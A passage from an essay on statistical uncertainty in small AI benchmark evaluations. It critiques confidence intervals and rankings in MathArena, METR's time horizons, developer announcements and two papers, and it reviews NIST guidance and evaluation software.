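The count also overstates good practice, because it includes any statistics, whether or not they suit the claim. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues credit GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for reporting standard deviations over several runs, which measure the variation between runs but not the variation from the choice of questions. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the 16% figure does not mean that every reported difference is noise. For example, a 20-point gap on thousands of questions hardly needs a significance test.

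For most benchmarks in the survey, the assumption that items are random draws from a super-population has no basis in how the items were chosen. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random, and 7.0% drew all of them that way. Another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data were easily available. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

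The review leaves out evaluations that companies release without peer review, which include many of the small evaluations people read about.

### Mathematics competitions with 6 to 40 problems

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on competition problems from 2025, usually within days of each contest, so models released before a contest could not have trained on its problems. The 162 problems came from seven sources, with 6 to 40 problems each. Each model attempted each problem four times.

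They report a 95% interval for every score, which is more than most evaluators do. They calculate it with the normal approximation and count every answer as an independent observation, so 30 problems with four runs each become n = 120. This pooling mistake makes the interval too narrow for any claim about problems outside the test set.

The error grows with ρ, the share of the variance that lies between problems. Averaging four runs per problem reduces the variance to (1 + 3ρ)/4 of its single-run value, but pooling assumes it falls to a quarter. The distribution that Wang fitted to recorded results implies a ρ of one half. The table applies this value to GPT-5, the top-scoring model overall, and also shows the extreme case in which all four runs of a problem give the same result (ρ = 1).

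| Contest | Problems | GPT-5's score | Published margin | Margin with ρ = 0.5 | Margin with identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 95.0% | ± 3.9 | ± 6.2 | ± 7.8 |
| HMMT | 30 | 88.3% | ± 5.7 | ± 9.1 | ± 11.5 |
| CMIMC | 40 | 90.0% | ± 4.6 | ± 7.3 | ± 9.3 |
| Project Euler | 20 | 55.0% | ± 10.9 | ± 17.2 | ± 21.8 |

Balunovic and colleagues defend the four-run average with an experiment. They drew 100 solutions per problem from each of four models, formed 25 four-run scores for each model, and found that these scores were close together. Every score used the same problems, so the experiment shows only that scores on those problems are stable.

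Their other argument, that model rankings on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC had correlations above 0.8, is better because it tests whether results carry over to new problems. But the models' AIME scores ranged from 3% to 95%, and with such a wide spread the correlation can be high even when models with similar scores change places. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0% on BRUMO, another 30-problem contest, and 58.1% on CMIMC. One Qwen3 model scored 92.5% on AIME, where its rank interval was 1 to 12, and 45.8% on BRUMO, where it came last of 32. The low BRUMO score may be due to a technical fault, which a confidence interval doesn't account for, since Balunovic and colleagues mention that some providers cut long outputs short.

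The rank intervals come from paired sign-flip permutation tests of each model against every other model. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models that did significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that did significantly worse. This is a good way to present a leaderboard because it shows ties directly, but it has two weaknesses. First, the test flips the sign of each answer separately, whereas a claim about other problems requires flipping all four answers to a problem together. This probably matters less here than it does for the scores, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty. Second, the procedure doesn't correct for the number of tests, and the AIME ranking has 51 models.

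Balunovic and colleagues name GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 as the top performers, with the highest averages over the four final-answer contests (91.3%, 90.6% and 90.4%). Their rank intervals don't establish that these are the best three models. The intervals for the three run from 1 to 4 or 5, and the fourth model's runs from 1 to 7, so it could easily belong among the top three. The results do support their broader conclusion that the contests can separate most models. For example, GPT-5 averaged 14 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rank interval is 12 to 17.

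The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, and human graders mark each out of 7. GPT-5 averaged 16.0 points out of 42 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.3. A paired t-test on the six problem averages gives an interval of roughly −10 to +16 points for the gap. No two of the six models could differ significantly under a sign-flip test on problems, because all six scored zero on the last problem. That leaves at most five non-zero differences, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.0625. Balunovic and colleagues rightly advise caution in comparing models with similar scores on this contest.

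They also predicted that models might solve nearly everything in the final-answer contests by 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists MathArena's newer sets, which include 30 AIME problems, 33 from HMMT and 12 in a harder collection called Apex. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) records MathArena's scores for two models as of September 18, 2026:

| Set | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 100% | 100% |
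| HMMT February 2026 | 98.48% | 95.45% |
| Apex | 80.21% | 81.25% |

The AIME result does not show which of the two models is better, and each could still fail on up to 9.5% of similar problems. The Apex percentages correspond to 77 and 78 correct answers out of 96, from eight runs of each of 12 problems. A leaderboard sorted by Apex score would put Opus 4.8 first because of one answer.

Bean and colleagues note that AIME problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, because contestants have no calculators. Success on AIME would not predict success with larger numbers, no matter how many AIME problems a model had solved.

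### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reports a time horizon for each model instead of an average score. A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it, either measured or estimated. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each model's results that gives the probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

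In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The suite has about 80 families of related tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, described in a March note (METR, 2026). METR resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Each task in a large family also gets less weight. In a family of 16, each task counts a quarter as much as a task with no relatives.

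This design treats the family as the independent unit, which is appropriate for a claim about other tasks. The resulting intervals are wide, and the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that they are too wide to be useful. Its main example is that the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the second model was plainly more capable. In its reply, METR accepts that the intervals are large but attributes most of their width to uncertainty about the task suite, and maintains that the differences between models are generally significant.

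METR is right that overlap between confidence intervals is a poor test for models that attempted the same tasks. But readers cannot tell from the published intervals how much uncertainty a paired comparison would remove, because METR bootstraps each model separately. To compare two models, the analyst should use the same drawn families and tasks for both and calculate the ratio of their horizons in each draw. The interval for that ratio would show whether one model's horizon is longer.

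After the change of suite, METR found that the new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals. This was only a modest check on the intervals, because just 73 of the 228 tasks were new, and with so much overlap the estimates would have agreed fairly well even if the old intervals had been somewhat too narrow.

Both sides agree that the suite has too few long tasks. METR says in its reply that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already beyond what the suite could measure accurately, and warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite is large enough in total, but the estimate for a strong model depends mostly on the few tasks the model sometimes fails.

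High reliability is even harder to measure. In another note, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length. The rule of three gives the same number. METR also says that the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

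The long-term trend in METR's data is well supported, because time horizons have grown by much more than the width of a confidence interval. Comparisons of two models released a few months apart need the paired analysis.

### Scores in announcements and the news

Developers' claims often reach the public as a single difference between two models' scores. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with partial credit. The article gives no confidence interval. With 113 shared tasks, a 5.5-point difference is significant only if the paired differences have a standard deviation below about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is possible for partial-credit scores, but a reader would need the per-task results to check.

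The two scores also cover different sets of tasks. Astra's average includes all 122, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard dropped nine on which a fallback model had been used. If, for example, Astra averaged 50% overall and got full marks on those nine, its average on the shared tasks would be 46%, and most of its lead would disappear. If it instead scored below its average on the nine, its lead on the shared tasks would be larger than reported. Comparing both models on the 113 shared tasks would have removed this uncertainty without any new runs.

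Models that score near zero are hard to rank in a small evaluation. In AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office projects from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. That is about three tasks, and if each task was run once, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.7% to 9.3%. The upper limit is below 10%, which supports the headline that even the best model fails at most such work. The results would not support a ranking by complete solutions, because a model that solved nothing would differ from the leader on only three tasks, with an exact p-value of 0.25. The share of criteria met is a better basis for comparing the models.

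Some evaluations are too small for any confidence interval to be useful. A staff member at Epoch AI gave agents three tasks to test whether they could take over the staff member's job. The author chose the tasks to cover different obstacles and took them mostly from their own work. Even three clear successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 63%, and the tasks are not a random sample. The author acknowledges this in the essay and presents the test as subjective. The essay is useful for its description of what the agents did well and badly, which a pass rate would not show.

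### Two papers that state what they could not detect

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compares ways of getting better answers from small models, such as asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own work. The baseline generates the same amount of text in repeated attempts and takes the most common answer. Results from an earlier study had favoured this baseline, but that study used 100 questions per dataset and reported no intervals or tests. Mirzaei used 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, paired every comparison by question, bootstrapped the questions and applied Holm's correction within each combination of model and benchmark. Across 36 comparisons with the baseline, the other methods were significantly better in none and significantly worse in ten, and the remaining 26 comparisons were inconclusive.

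Before giving these results, Mirzaei states that the study could identify gaps of "roughly five to six percentage points or larger", because the standard error of a paired difference was typically 2.6 points. That is the smallest observed gap that would be significant in a single test. For the study to have 80% power, the true gap would have to be about 7.3 points, and larger with the correction for several methods.

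Mirzaei says the most important limitation is that the bootstrap resamples questions, so the intervals leave out variation between runs. This seems too pessimistic. Each method ran once per question with its own random seed, so random variation between runs already adds to the spread that the bootstrap measures.

When the smaller models picked the best of their own eight attempts, they scored 5 to 17 points lower than when the most common answer was used. For the largest model, the loss was 2.0 points on one benchmark (interval −5.3 to +0.7) and 1.3 on the other (−4.7 to +2.0). Mirzaei's abstract describes this as the point where picking stops being harmful, which goes slightly too far because the intervals still include a loss of about 5 points. The results section states more carefully that 150 questions cannot distinguish the two methods.

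Mirzaei is also unusually frank about which comparisons are independent. Three methods that repeatedly rework an answer scored below the baseline in all 16 of their comparisons. Treating these as 16 independent coin tosses would give a p-value far below 0.001. But comparisons on the same model and benchmark share their questions and baseline, so Mirzaei prefers to count the six model-benchmark combinations, which gives 0.016. Even that slightly overstates the evidence, because all the models answered the same 150 questions from each benchmark.

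The second paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), studies debate as a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A strong model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. The researchers compared this setup with a judge who hears only the proposer, using 976 programming problems, 120 logic puzzles and five pairings of strong and weak models. Debate raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, by 14 to 16 points in three pairings. In the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant.

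Elasky and colleagues calculate minimum detectable effects of about 3.3 and 4.6 points for these two results. They conclude that debate gave no improvement larger than about 3 to 5 points, instead of calling the results zero. This is much more informative than "no significant difference", but the confidence intervals, with upper limits of +3.7 and +3.1, better show which improvements the results rule out.

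The paper's main explanation is based on a much smaller sample. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and not in the other two. The unit for this claim is the pairing, so n is 5, and adding programming problems would not increase it. There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so a measure unrelated to the effect of debate would rank those three highest one time in ten. The researchers had also considered another measure, which did not fit. They call their explanation a hypothesis, which is the strongest claim the data allow, and warn in the introduction about having only five pairings.

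The intervals Elasky and colleagues report also don't account for the effect of how the judge's instructions are worded. In one pairing, the improvement was 14.0 points, with an interval of 10.5 to 17.8. With simpler instructions, it fell to 7.3 points, well below that interval. They treat the lower figure as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

### Official guidance

NIST released its voluntary guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until March 31. NIST's page showed no final version in June 2026. The guide covers agents as well as language models, and its three parts deal with choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. AI 800-3, the statistical report by Keller and colleagues, covers intervals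 in much more detail.

According to Arawjo, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines for evaluators to report confidence intervals and reduce the errors of model judges, but the guidelines don't specify which methods to use when there are few scenarios. An evaluator could follow them by reporting a normal-approximation interval for 30 perfect scores, which would run from 100% to 100%.

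Guidelines in neighbouring fields are also incomplete or give doubtful advice on small samples. Arawjo cites one for software engineers that suggests bootstrap comparisons, which often perform poorly in small samples. Arawjo also cites one for human-computer interaction researchers that recommends modestly sized test sets without explaining how to analyse them.

### What the software calculates

Many evaluation tools don't calculate uncertainty. Arawjo found no uncertainty estimates in promptfoo or Weights & Biases Weave, two commercial tools. Another tool, LLM Comparator, displays 95% intervals with no description of how they are calculated. ChainForge, an earlier tool that Arawjo helped build, draws bar charts without error bars, which Arawjo now says encourages overconfident decisions.

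Inspect averages the runs of each scenario, which avoids the pooling mistake in the MathArena scores. But multiplying its standard error by 1.96 still gives an interval based on the normal approximation. For a small pass/fail evaluation, it is better to take the number of passes from Inspect and calculate a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval separately.

The evalci library offers both of those intervals for a single pass/fail score. Its comparison function is less suited to small evaluations. Chandrahas explains that it reports a bootstrap interval for the gap whichever paired test the user chooses. For models A and B in the invented example, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.070, while a percentile bootstrap interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. The same line of output would then show a non-significant difference and an interval that excludes zero. With 30 scenarios, the Bonett-Price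 interval is safer to report with the test.

Its power calculator also starts from a large-sample formula, which assumes two separate groups. For pass rates of 80% and 60%, it would give about 80 scenarios, compared with 46 for a paired design with as many discordant pairs as A and B had. The higher number is conservative, but the extra 34 scenarios could take months of work in an agent evaluation. The library has a simulation option that allows for shared difficulty, which Chandrahas describes as only indicative.

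Arawjo's evalstats is the only one of the three designed for fewer than 100 scenarios. It chooses the method based on the type of score and the number of scenarios, widens the intervals when there are several comparisons, and puts models it cannot distinguish in the same rank band. It prints confidence intervals rather than standard errors because Arawjo thinks standard errors assume a normal distribution and encourage overconfidence. It requires at least 15 scenarios, so it would report nothing for the 12 Apex problems or the six Olympiad problems.
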